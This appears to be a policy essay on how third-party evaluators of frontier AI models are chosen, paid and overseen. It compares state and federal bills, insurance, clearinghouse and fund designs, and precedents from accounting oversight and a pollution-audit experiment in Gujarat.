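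SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating IVOs. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, in keeping with Hadfield's idea. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity. When deciding whom to designate, it must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. The EU Code defines independence very similarly but also rules out financial dependence. SB 813 instead allows payment at market rates and asks the IVO to make sure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement.

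An earlier version of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated the verifiers, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured party proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption, and under the final law a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. LawAI's essay says SB 813 failed, which is true only of the version with the presumption.

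From January 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, bars anyone who hasn't joined a public register from selling or conducting audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the text requires applicants to describe their procedures and any certifications and to pay a fee, but not to pass a competence test. Registration is therefore weaker than a licence, although the agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules.

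Those rules deal with several familiar conflicts:

- A firm can't audit controls that it materially helped to design or operate.
- An individual can't seek a job with the developer while auditing it.
- A firm can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit, but the final law has no such waiting period. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

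AB 1405 may apply more widely than intended. A review of whether a developer follows its published safety framework might count as an audit of controls, because California law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, though a test of whether a model can hack into a network probably wouldn't. METR could then need to register before doing some of the work it now does under private agreements. It would also have to report any material gaps in its access, which it mostly does already, but the report would go to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to publish it.

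Connecticut is testing whether companies will seek verification without being ordered to. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) authorised a pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), with a separate evaluation of the results. Kalkar and colleagues report that the IVOs would check AI systems against standards set by the state, and that a verified company could cite the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. If few companies take part, that would be evidence against relying on voluntary certificates.

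Other states have done less. Virginia ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would let the attorney general issue voluntary licences and revoke them if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal testing centre, then still called CAISI, would license IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. An IVO that found an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene.

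The draft would also strengthen the centre. ArcaMax reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times the centre's current budget, in addition to licence fees, and would allow higher pay for technical experts. But the centre's authority would end three years after enactment, which is a short time to write standards, license verifiers and learn which ones do good work.

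Some in the industry objected to what they called an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But the draft would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, Kalkar and colleagues note. Immunity would keep developers from suing to punish a harsh finding. It would also protect an IVO that carelessly passed a dangerous model, which would remove one reason to be thorough.

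The sponsors and four colleagues introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest frontier developers to undergo regular assessments by licensed IVOs. According to BillTrack50, the commerce secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override state laws that impose new audit duties on developers. It could therefore void Illinois's audit rule just as that rule takes effect. Illinois's Act partly provides for this by letting developers comply through a designated federal law with equivalent or stricter audits.

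AI companies have made their own proposals. According to Fathom, OpenAI's blueprint would let developers hire their own auditors, and the federal centre would set only the audit method. Anthropic's framework, published in June, called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators.

The confidential bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was weaker. After Politico published it in October, The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues put the threshold at a disaster that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Proving imminence requires very good evidence, so the evaluator's quality matters more, but the bill dropped the licence that might have ensured that quality.

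Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would go further by making risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, placing evaluators inside the labs, and letting the government block risky training. These evaluators could see much more than the documents that Illinois guarantees. A statute based on the outline would still have to specify who assigns them.

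As of early December, Congress has enacted none of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to House committees the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and strong AI legislation has become much more likely, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* from the news site Transformer. President Trump would still have to sign any such bill, and Axios reports that his adviser David Sacks has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

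### Appointing the reviewer at the firm's expense

A government can name a reviewer without paying for one, as in British financial regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, can require a review of a firm's activities by an outside expert, called a "skilled person", at the firm's expense.

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gives the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) two ways to get an expert report on a firm. It can order the firm to commission the report from someone the FCA has nominated or approved, or it can appoint the expert itself and recover the cost from the firm. An expert appointed by the FCA has no reason to please the firm in the hope of another review, even though the firm pays. The FCA also decides what the report must cover.

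With a comparable power, a regulator could have chosen who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, ordered OpenAI to let them query the model involved, given them more than six days and charged OpenAI for the work. The regulator might well have chosen METR too, but METR would then have answered to the regulator rather than to the company under investigation.

The FCA uses these reviews when it has a particular concern, so this approach suits incidents and doubtful safety reports better than routine annual audits. The FCA can also choose from many accountants, lawyers and consultants, but in frontier AI, a regulator that excluded everyone who had worked with the developers would have hardly anyone to appoint.

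Kalkar and colleagues adapt the idea for disputes. If a company contested an IVO's findings, a different IVO with no part in the original evaluation would give a second opinion. They would also limit the developer's control over access:

1. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that sets out its question, its methods and the evidence it needs.
2. An oversight body checks that the requests are proportionate to the question and the risk.
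3. If the company objects, it has to propose an alternative.
4. If they can't agree, a neutral arbitrator makes a binding decision.

An IVO that still lacked the evidence could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. This rule is sensible because a developer could otherwise improve its result by withholding whatever looked bad. As an example of how easily information can go missing, the paper cites Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system and failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data. That hampered later audits, even though the auditor was part of the state government.

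The procedure would suit a scheduled assessment better than an urgent one. If a release were planned for next week, even quick arbitration might come too late, unless the law also delayed the release until the dispute was over.

### Does a licence stop developers from hiring their own referee?

LawAI objects to the IVO model because licensed verifiers would still depend on developers for business. Licensing removes incompetent or openly corrupt verifiers, but the rest would still have a reason to please the developers who hire them.

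Supporters of licensing can point to the conflict-of-interest rules in Illinois and California. Both states forbid fees that depend on the result, and California can withdraw a designation from an IVO that loses its independence. These rules would catch a developer that offered a bonus for a clean report, but not an auditor that earned $5 million from a developer this year and softened a finding in the hope of earning the same next year. Nobody would need to mention the arrangement, and an outsider would have trouble telling leniency from an honest difference of opinion.

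In her proposal for New York, Schwab argues that developers who choose and pay their assessors gain leverage over the findings, even when conflict-of-interest rules apply. She recommends accreditation as the standard solution. But accredited assessors also want repeat business, so accreditation addresses her worry about competence much better than her worry about leverage. Her plan would allow developer-chosen assessors only for a transitional period of perhaps 18 months, which implies that someone else would choose afterwards, though she doesn't specify who.

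A better reply is that governments could abuse the power to assign evaluators or use it badly. A government could send a hostile evaluator to a company it dislikes and a friendly one to a company it favours. This is a realistic fear in the United States, where the administration is fighting Anthropic in court and may soon license the people who judge the company's models. Officials might also choose badly, for example by sending a cybersecurity firm to examine a biological risk, whereas a developer often knows which specialist it needs.

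These are good reasons to limit the regulator's discretion, but they don't show that the developer should keep choosing its evaluators. The regulator could publish its criteria, give reasons for each appointment and let the developer object to a particular evaluator, much as the European Commission does under Article 92. An intermediary independent of both could also assign evaluators. The developer can still explain what expertise a test requires without choosing which organisation supplies it.

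Competition could also benefit the public if verifiers competed for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. They would still have a reason to improve their tests, and leniency would no longer win them business. Hadfield's argument for competition depends on there being rival verifiers and a government that can judge their work, but it doesn't obviously depend on the developer choosing among them.

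### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor that passes a dangerous model may lose some reputation and, under the Great American AI Act draft, would have been largely safe from lawsuits.

Insurance would probably also shift the choice of evaluator from the developer to the insurer. Before selling a policy, an insurer would want to know how the model behaves and how well the developer controls it. It could hire METR or another specialist to assess this, and refuse cover if the developer denied the evaluator the access it needed. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer that ignored risks to win business would be risking its own money.

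But insurers work best with frequent, moderate losses. They can price car insurance because they have records of millions of accidents, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Supporters can answer that insurers cover unfamiliar risks by charging more for the uncertainty, which would give developers a reason to pay for better tests. Even so, the public would learn little about how dangerous a model was from a premium based mostly on guesswork.

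A more serious problem is that insurers will spend too little on preventing the worst disasters, because policy limits cap their losses. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. But an insurer whose liability stops at $1 billion has an expected loss of only $1 million a year, and it would lose no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one. Raising the limit helps only up to the amount the insurer can pay.

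The American nuclear industry has faced this problem for decades. Plant operators must carry private insurance, a pool funded by the whole industry covers larger losses, and federal law caps total liability. A similar pool could cover more AI damage than a single insurer could, and would give developers a reason to worry about each other's safety. But the government also licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and has never left their safety to insurers alone.

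Insurance depends on liability law as well. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, a court might hold only the criminal liable, and the developer's insurer would owe nothing. A legislature that wanted insurers to police misuse would first have to make developers liable for it, and such a law may be harder to pass than an audit requirement.

Fathom lists access to insurance among the rewards that could draw companies into voluntary verification, and an insurer might well demand an IVO's report before covering a model. For ordinary injuries and property damage, combining insurance with verification could discipline both the developer and the verifier. But the public would bear most of the loss from a disaster larger than any insurer could pay for, which is a reason to give a public authority a say in who verifies models.

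## The case for an independent clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would collect fees from developers and assign evaluators to them. This would take the choice of evaluator away from developers without giving it to the officials who regulate them.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose an independent clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They want AI to have a system like the one for public companies, in which accountants accredited by an independent board check the books.

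The proposed Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would be a federal body that directly oversees AI auditing firms, accredits auditors against minimum standards, and provides steady funding so that new firms can enter the market. The money would come from an industry fee that developers opt into. The clearinghouse would also assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary, whereas the licensing bills in Congress would let developers choose among qualified evaluators.

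### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would legally require developers to pay, and they describe in more detail who would hold each power. An oversight body would decide which independent verification organisations (IVOs) qualify, and for what kind of work. For example, an IVO qualified to assess AI tutors would not automatically qualify to run hacking tests. A fund administrator, within the oversight body but with its own governance, would collect the fees and select, assign and pay the IVOs. An allocation committee would oversee the assignments. Its members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they had one. Developers and IVOs would not help govern the fund.

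The paper argues that developers should pay the fee because they profit from the risky product and know the most about its risks, but may spend too little on understanding them. It compares the fee to the one American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their clinical trials.

The fund would spend most of its money on ordinary evaluations. Some would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking fixes, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. The fund would also give grants for training, shared methods and new evaluators.

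### One model, from fee to public statement

Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Kestrel, and the law requires an outside evaluation of its hacking ability. The developer has already paid its fee, which depends on how much evaluation its models are likely to need. The fund administrator invites bids. The developer can give technical advice, for instance that Kestrel hacks well only when it can use tools for several days, but it has no vote on which evaluator gets the work.

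Each bid takes the form of the plan that an IVO has to write before testing. Three qualified IVOs respond:

- The first would send queries to the finished product, for $300,000.
- The second would test a helpful-only version and fine-tune it, for $700,000.
- The third would run the same tests and also study records of how the developer's staff use Kestrel, for $900,000.

The reviewers look at technical quality, security, expertise and staffing before they compare prices. They reject the cheapest bid because querying the finished product could miss abilities that the safeguards hide. The other two bids are both good enough, but the third IVO examined the developer's previous model, so the work rotates to the second.

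The developer then complains that the second IVO once wrote a harsh review of its safety practices. This objection should fail, because a company can challenge an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualification. If the IVO's lead investigator owned shares in a competitor, the developer would have a much better case. Kalkar and colleagues don't name the body that would rule on such a challenge. It would most likely be the arbitration authority that also settles disputes over access.

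The table follows the decisions about access to Kestrel.

| Stage | What happens | Who sets access | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding | The IVO asks for a helpful-only version, fine-tuning and four weeks of testing | The IVO, in its plan | Nobody yet, since this is only a bid |
| Approval | Officials check that the requests suit the question and the risk, and that the IVO can keep secrets | The oversight body | The arbitration authority |
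| Refusal | The developer won't allow fine-tuning and offers to run the training itself on the IVO's examples | The IVO and the developer, if they can agree | The arbitration authority, whose decision is binding |
| Testing | The IVO sees signs of a hidden ability and asks for internal records | The IVO asks, and the oversight body reviews any change in scope or budget | The arbitration authority |
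| Disputed finding | Another IVO needs to check one of the results | Presumably the oversight body | Presumably the arbitration authority |

The administrator pays the IVO in stages, for example when the IVO finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits its final assessment. The administrator doesn't need to see the findings to make these payments. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

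Now suppose the IVO reports that Kestrel broke into three of ten well-defended test networks. The developer and the oversight body receive the full report. The developer adds a safeguard, which the IVO tests. The developer also disputes one of the three break-ins, so the fund administrator chooses one or more other IVOs to examine that result and pays them from the reserve. Any remaining disagreement stays on the record. The public gets a structured statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations.

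This procedure does not stop the developer from releasing Kestrel. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and let regulators, courts, insurers and customers decide how to act on them. If a legislature wanted a bad result to delay a release, it would have to give some other body the power to order the delay.

The public might also learn less than it does from the best voluntary evaluations. METR published its whole October review of Anthropic's risk report, whereas this design guarantees only a statement about each evaluation and anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. A short statement about every covered model could still be more useful than detailed reviews of the few developers that invite them. But the law would need to let IVOs publish more than the minimum, or outsiders might never see more than the statement.

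### The earlier assessment fund

Both designs build on older proposals. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a survey of auditing in other fields, found significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. It warned that when a company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the audit may in practice be no different from a self-audit.

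*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out a specific plan for the central fund, modeled on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed a person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, without waiting for the state to require it.

Under the plan, leading AI companies would voluntarily pay into an AI Assessment Fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Even the lower figure equals the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, choose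 the assessors, pay them and rotate them after a set period. Having an outsider run the fund would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors pooling resources.

Like the compulsory fund, this one separates the developer from the evaluator's pay, and it could start without a new law. But it needs an industry body to set it up and companies to keep contributing. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company usually records the rent as an operating cost, so it could pay much less than a rival that builds its own data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues' fee avoids this problem because it is based on the amount of evaluation work.

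### What the accounting board shows

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the main American example of requiring companies to fund oversight of their auditors. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, describes how the board is funded. Each year the board sets a fee to cover its costs and divides it among public companies and securities brokers and dealers. The SEC must approve both the fee and the budget.

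The PCAOB's fee for 2026 is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). A compulsory fee can therefore support a substantial institution without general tax revenue. Far fewer companies would pay an AI fee, so each would have to pay more or the institution would have to be much smaller.

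However, the fee funds the board, not the audits. *Outsider Oversight* classifies financial auditing as a system in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The board can punish careless auditors, but it doesn't assign auditors to companies. It is a good precedent for collecting a fee and inspecting evaluators' work, but not a precedent for assigning evaluators.

The same survey suggests that assignment by a neutral body would be unusual. It classifies ten American third-party audit programmes, from organic food labels to nursing homes. The audited party selects and pays the auditors in the six programmes that use private auditors, and the regulator does so in the four that use public ones. None has a neutral body that assigns private auditors to companies. The nearest examples are an experiment that randomly assigned environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and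 a proposed American board for assigning credit ratings.

The accounting board's experience also shows that income from fees doesn't make an institution independent of politics. Its 2026 budget is 9.4% smaller than its 2025 budget, and its chair's pay fell by 52%. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called supervision of the board a crucial check on its authority and described the fee as in effect a tax on public companies. Federal rules on automatic spending cuts also required the board to hold back $20.6 million.

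The board has also been changing its own rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board proposed withdrawing some quality-control standards from 2024, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was also planning to close its office for investors' interests. Some of these changes may be sensible ways to save money. But an AI clearinghouse with the same structure could become less demanding after an election, even if it collected every fee on time.

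### What the Health Effects Institute shows

The Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, is a closer example of how a neutral body could allocate work. It typically gets balanced funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, according to *HEI Sponsors*. The institute consults its sponsors about research priorities, but its research committee invites competing proposals and selects the studies, according to a federal grant description on HigherGov. A separate committee reviews the results and publishes commentaries on them.

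The Health Effects Institute's arrangement resembles the bidding for Kestrel, since the companies help to pay and can comment on the questions but don't choose who answers them. The institute has operated for more than 45 years, and its industry sponsors have not kept it from publishing inconvenient results. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* describes a study finding that national limits on vehicle emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, a result that supports rules that cost carmakers money.

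The institute's researchers study general questions, though, such as how traffic fumes affect health. They mostly don't need carmakers' secrets, and carmakers can sell cars without waiting for their results. An AI evaluator examines one company's product, often before its release, and the company loses money if the work takes too long. The institute also gets its core funding from both industry and government, which have different interests. If only AI developers financed a fund, its sponsors would mostly want the same things, including a low fee and quick results.

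### Who would stay out

An opt-in fee is easier to introduce than a compulsory one, but the developers most in need of scrutiny may not opt in. Those that do could threaten to leave when they dislike an assignment. A clearinghouse that needed their money might stop assigning the evaluators they feared, which would bring back evaluator shopping without any developer openly choosing its evaluator.

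Putting the money where a company can't take it back solves only part of this problem. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

Supporters of a voluntary start have two partial replies. The first is that insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest this, though they admit that it is hard to arrange for risks that could affect the whole world at once. The second is that membership could become compulsory later. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the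 United States.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) discusses that proposal and recommends that each company commit to providing both money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The agreement would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. It would protect the clearinghouse if members lost enthusiasm, but it wouldn't bring in a developer that had never signed.

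Only mandatory participation would fully answer the objection, as Kalkar and colleagues accept, but their fund needs a law. An opt-in clearinghouse could begin sooner and test the assignment procedure on willing companies, though its early results would be weak evidence of how unwilling companies would behave.

### Capture and shared mistakes

Developers that can't choose their evaluators would have a strong reason to influence the body that does. Nguyen and colleagues see this danger in any industry-funded regulator. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, whose board must have more public members than industry members. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually neglects the public's priorities.

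In reply, Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, fixed terms, recusal, annual audits of the fund and a publicly accountable body that approves its budget. These would make crude favouritism difficult. However, they say only that the allocation committee should be "independently selected", not who would select it. This omission matters because whoever selected the committee would have great influence over every later assignment.

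An honest mistake by the committee could also spread to every developer in the country. If the committee wrongly decided that queries to the finished product were enough to test for hacking ability, it might accept shallow tests for all of them. When developers choose separately, at least some are likely to make different mistakes. The bidding helps because an IVO can propose a deeper test and explain why the shallow one would fail. The oversight body would also inspect the most consequential evaluations and a random sample of the others, and the reserve could pay another IVO to repeat a test. These safeguards work well against a careless evaluator, but less well if the committee, the inspectors and the evaluators share a mistaken belief.

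The field is small, and Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) on the risk of an intellectual "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' staff hold similar views about AI risk. The center also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A neutral allocator would not have fixed that, because the law defined what the auditors had to examine.

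Concentrating the work creates a security problem too. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A clearinghouse that only assigns evaluators wouldn't need to hold the models, but under Kalkar and colleagues' design the oversight body would hold the full report on each model, including weaknesses that developers had not yet fixed.

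Paying evaluators from the fund would also make them less inclined to be lenient, but it might not do much to make them accurate. An evaluator would be paid for following its plan and, unlike an insurer under LawAI's scheme, wouldn't have to pay for a disaster it failed to foresee. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by letting the results of quality inspections affect future assignments, but as with licensed verifiers, this works only if the inspectors notice the mistake.

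### Too few evaluators

An allocator can improve on the developer's choice only if it has several good evaluators to choose from. Adan and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found auditing concentrated in well-resourced places and short of shared standards and tools. Even fewer evaluators can test frontier models. Suppose six organisations could properly test a model for biological risk. If two had recently worked for the developer, one had staff who owned shares in the developer, and two were busy, the allocator would have only one left and could not rotate evaluators or make them compete.

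Both designs include money for new evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues would let small specialists form a consortium with one organisation in charge. But training and certification would take years, and the institutions to certify evaluators don't exist yet. The fund might help sooner, because a group that turns down developers' money to stay independent might accept money from a neutral source and hire more people.

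Rotation also uses up scarce experience. *Outsider Oversight* found mixed evidence for it in financial auditing. One study found few benefits from changing the partner in charge of an audit. Companies did correct their accounts more often in the first two years after a change, so a fresh look may have caught some errors. But auditors learn more about a company the longer they work with it. At a frontier developer, an evaluator might have to leave just after learning how the internal monitoring worked. Where only two or three organisations can do a job, frequent rotation would probably do more harm than good.

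### How long an assignment takes

Leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Suppose Kestrel's evaluation took three weeks for bids, one to choose among them, two for security checks and access, four for testing, and two for the developer's response and a retest. That makes 12 weeks even without a serious dispute, so the developer could have its next model ready before the public read the evaluation's results.

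Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation has to keep pace with releases, but they give no timetable for assignments and no faster procedure for urgent ones. Their rule that findings apply only to the version tested makes the problem worse, because someone would have to review each update. The simplest remedy would be to assign an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term, perhaps two years, instead of inviting bids for every model. The evaluator would pass the security checks once and could start as soon as a new model was ready. It would also have longer to become friendly with the developer's staff, but it wouldn't depend on the developer for its next contract.

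### Presidential control

The clearinghouse would need government authority, and recent court rulings have made it harder to give an American agency that authority while keeping it independent of the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of similar commissions at will as well.

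The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Collecting a compulsory fee and ordering a developer to open up its model would very likely count as executive power. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

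An earlier ruling, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress promised evaluators "adequate" access without defining it, judges would ultimately decide what that meant, even if the clearinghouse's experts understood the technology better.

Garcia and Siegel Singh treat these rulings as a reason to build their clearinghouse. They expect federal agencies to become less neutral, and want Congress to preserve a useful role for the agencies in overseeing private evaluators. This is a good argument for having private organisations run the tests, but a weaker one for having a federal clearinghouse assign them, because a president who could dismiss the clearinghouse's leaders could also pressure them over assignments.

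Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body could be private, like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. But universities seek ABET accreditation voluntarily, whereas developers would be required to pay the fund and obey the arbitrator. A private body could compel them only with the state's backing, which would give officials influence over it, as the SEC has over the accounting board. Kalkar and colleagues list political conflicts among evaluators as a problem for further research and offer no full solution to political pressure on the allocator.

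The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or require more than a simple majority, which could give members from the minority party a veto. Such rules would make it harder for a president to steer assignments, but empty seats or a deadlock could stop assignments altogether while developers kept releasing models. To keep assignments moving, the law could send the work to the next qualified evaluator on a published list whenever the committee failed to decide in time.

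## Does choosing and paying the evaluator bias the result?

A clearinghouse would take money, time and probably a new law, so it is worth creating only if developers' control over evaluators distorts what the evaluators report. There is little direct evidence from AI on whether this happens. Most measurements come from pollution auditing and credit rating.

### How bias gets in

Choosing an evaluator and paying it are separate powers. Anthropic chose METR without paying it, while a British bank can end up paying for a review by an expert the regulator chose. According to Manns (2013), in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, people who propose credit rating reforms tend to blame the bond issuer's power to select its rating agency, and not necessarily the fact that the issuer pays. If they are right, whether an evaluator is paid does not by itself determine whether it is biased.

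A developer's choice of evaluator can bias a result before testing begins. A developer that wants a mild report can hire an evaluator known for mild reports, or one whose methods are too weak to find much. This bias can exist even if everyone at the evaluator works honestly, so inspecting their conduct may not reveal it.

The hope of repeat business affects evaluators' work, even when they are unpaid. Unpaid evaluators gain data, influence and good recruits from having access, and they could lose that access by being too harsh.

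Other business between the evaluator and the developer creates a similar motive, as with Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code. If the evaluator, its staff or its owners hold equity in the developer, they gain directly when it prospers. Shared social and intellectual circles can bias an evaluation without any financial motive, because people go easier on friends and people with the same training tend to overlook the same risks. Even when the evaluator is unbiased, the public can get a biased account if the developer decides what the evaluator may publish.

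Leniency is especially hard to spot in tests for dangerous abilities, because it looks the same as low effort. An evaluator that puts little work into elicitation will find fewer dangerous abilities. A developer can therefore probably get a favourable result without asking for it, by offering a small budget and a short deadline.

### The arithmetic of evaluator shopping

Suppose a model is unsafe and each evaluator has a probability p of wrongly passing it. The developer hires n evaluators and publishes only the report it likes best. All n evaluators will fail the model with probability (1 − p)^n, so the developer gets at least one pass with probability

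1 − (1 − p)^n.

Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer that uses more of them is more likely to get at least one pass. If each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of giving a pass, the developer's chance of getting at least one is 36% with two evaluators, 49% with three, and about 67% with five.

Shopping for an evaluator also makes a published pass weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose the same evaluators would pass a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the model has a 50% chance of being safe. After a pass from a single evaluator, the reader should raise that estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the developer tried five evaluators and published one pass, the estimate should be about 60%, because at least one evaluator would almost certainly pass a safe model, and the chance that at least one would pass an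 unsafe model is about two in three. A reader who doesn't know about the other four evaluators would still estimate 82%.

The formula assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently, that each is equally likely to make one, and that the developer can afford them all and hide the failures. Independence is doubtful in such a small field. Evaluators use similar tests, so when one misses an ability, the others often will too. If they always agreed, hiring five would give the developer the same 20% chance of a pass as hiring one. Only a few organisations can test some risks properly, which also limits how many evaluators the developer can hire.

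The assumption that evaluators are equally lenient errs in the other direction. If the industry knows that one evaluator passes 80% of unsafe models, the developer can hire that evaluator first. It then pays for only one evaluation and has no embarrassing reports to hide. In practice, shopping for an evaluator would probably look more like this than like commissioning five secret evaluations.

Evaluators can wrongly fail a safe model, so a developer that seeks a second opinion isn't always shopping for a favorable result. A developer that thinks the first evaluator wrongly failed its model has good reason to ask another. Seeking a second opinion becomes misleading when the developer publishes only the second result.

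### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of what happens when companies lose control of their auditors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the part of this system in which the plant hires and pays a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

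The formal rules were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

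The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half in a reformed system for two years and left the rest as they were. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, a procedure called back-checking.
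- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the standard. For particulates, the fine solids in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and put 73% of them in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit.

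The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, whose audits the regulator was most likely to act on. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which gave plants slightly over it little reason to spend money on improvement.

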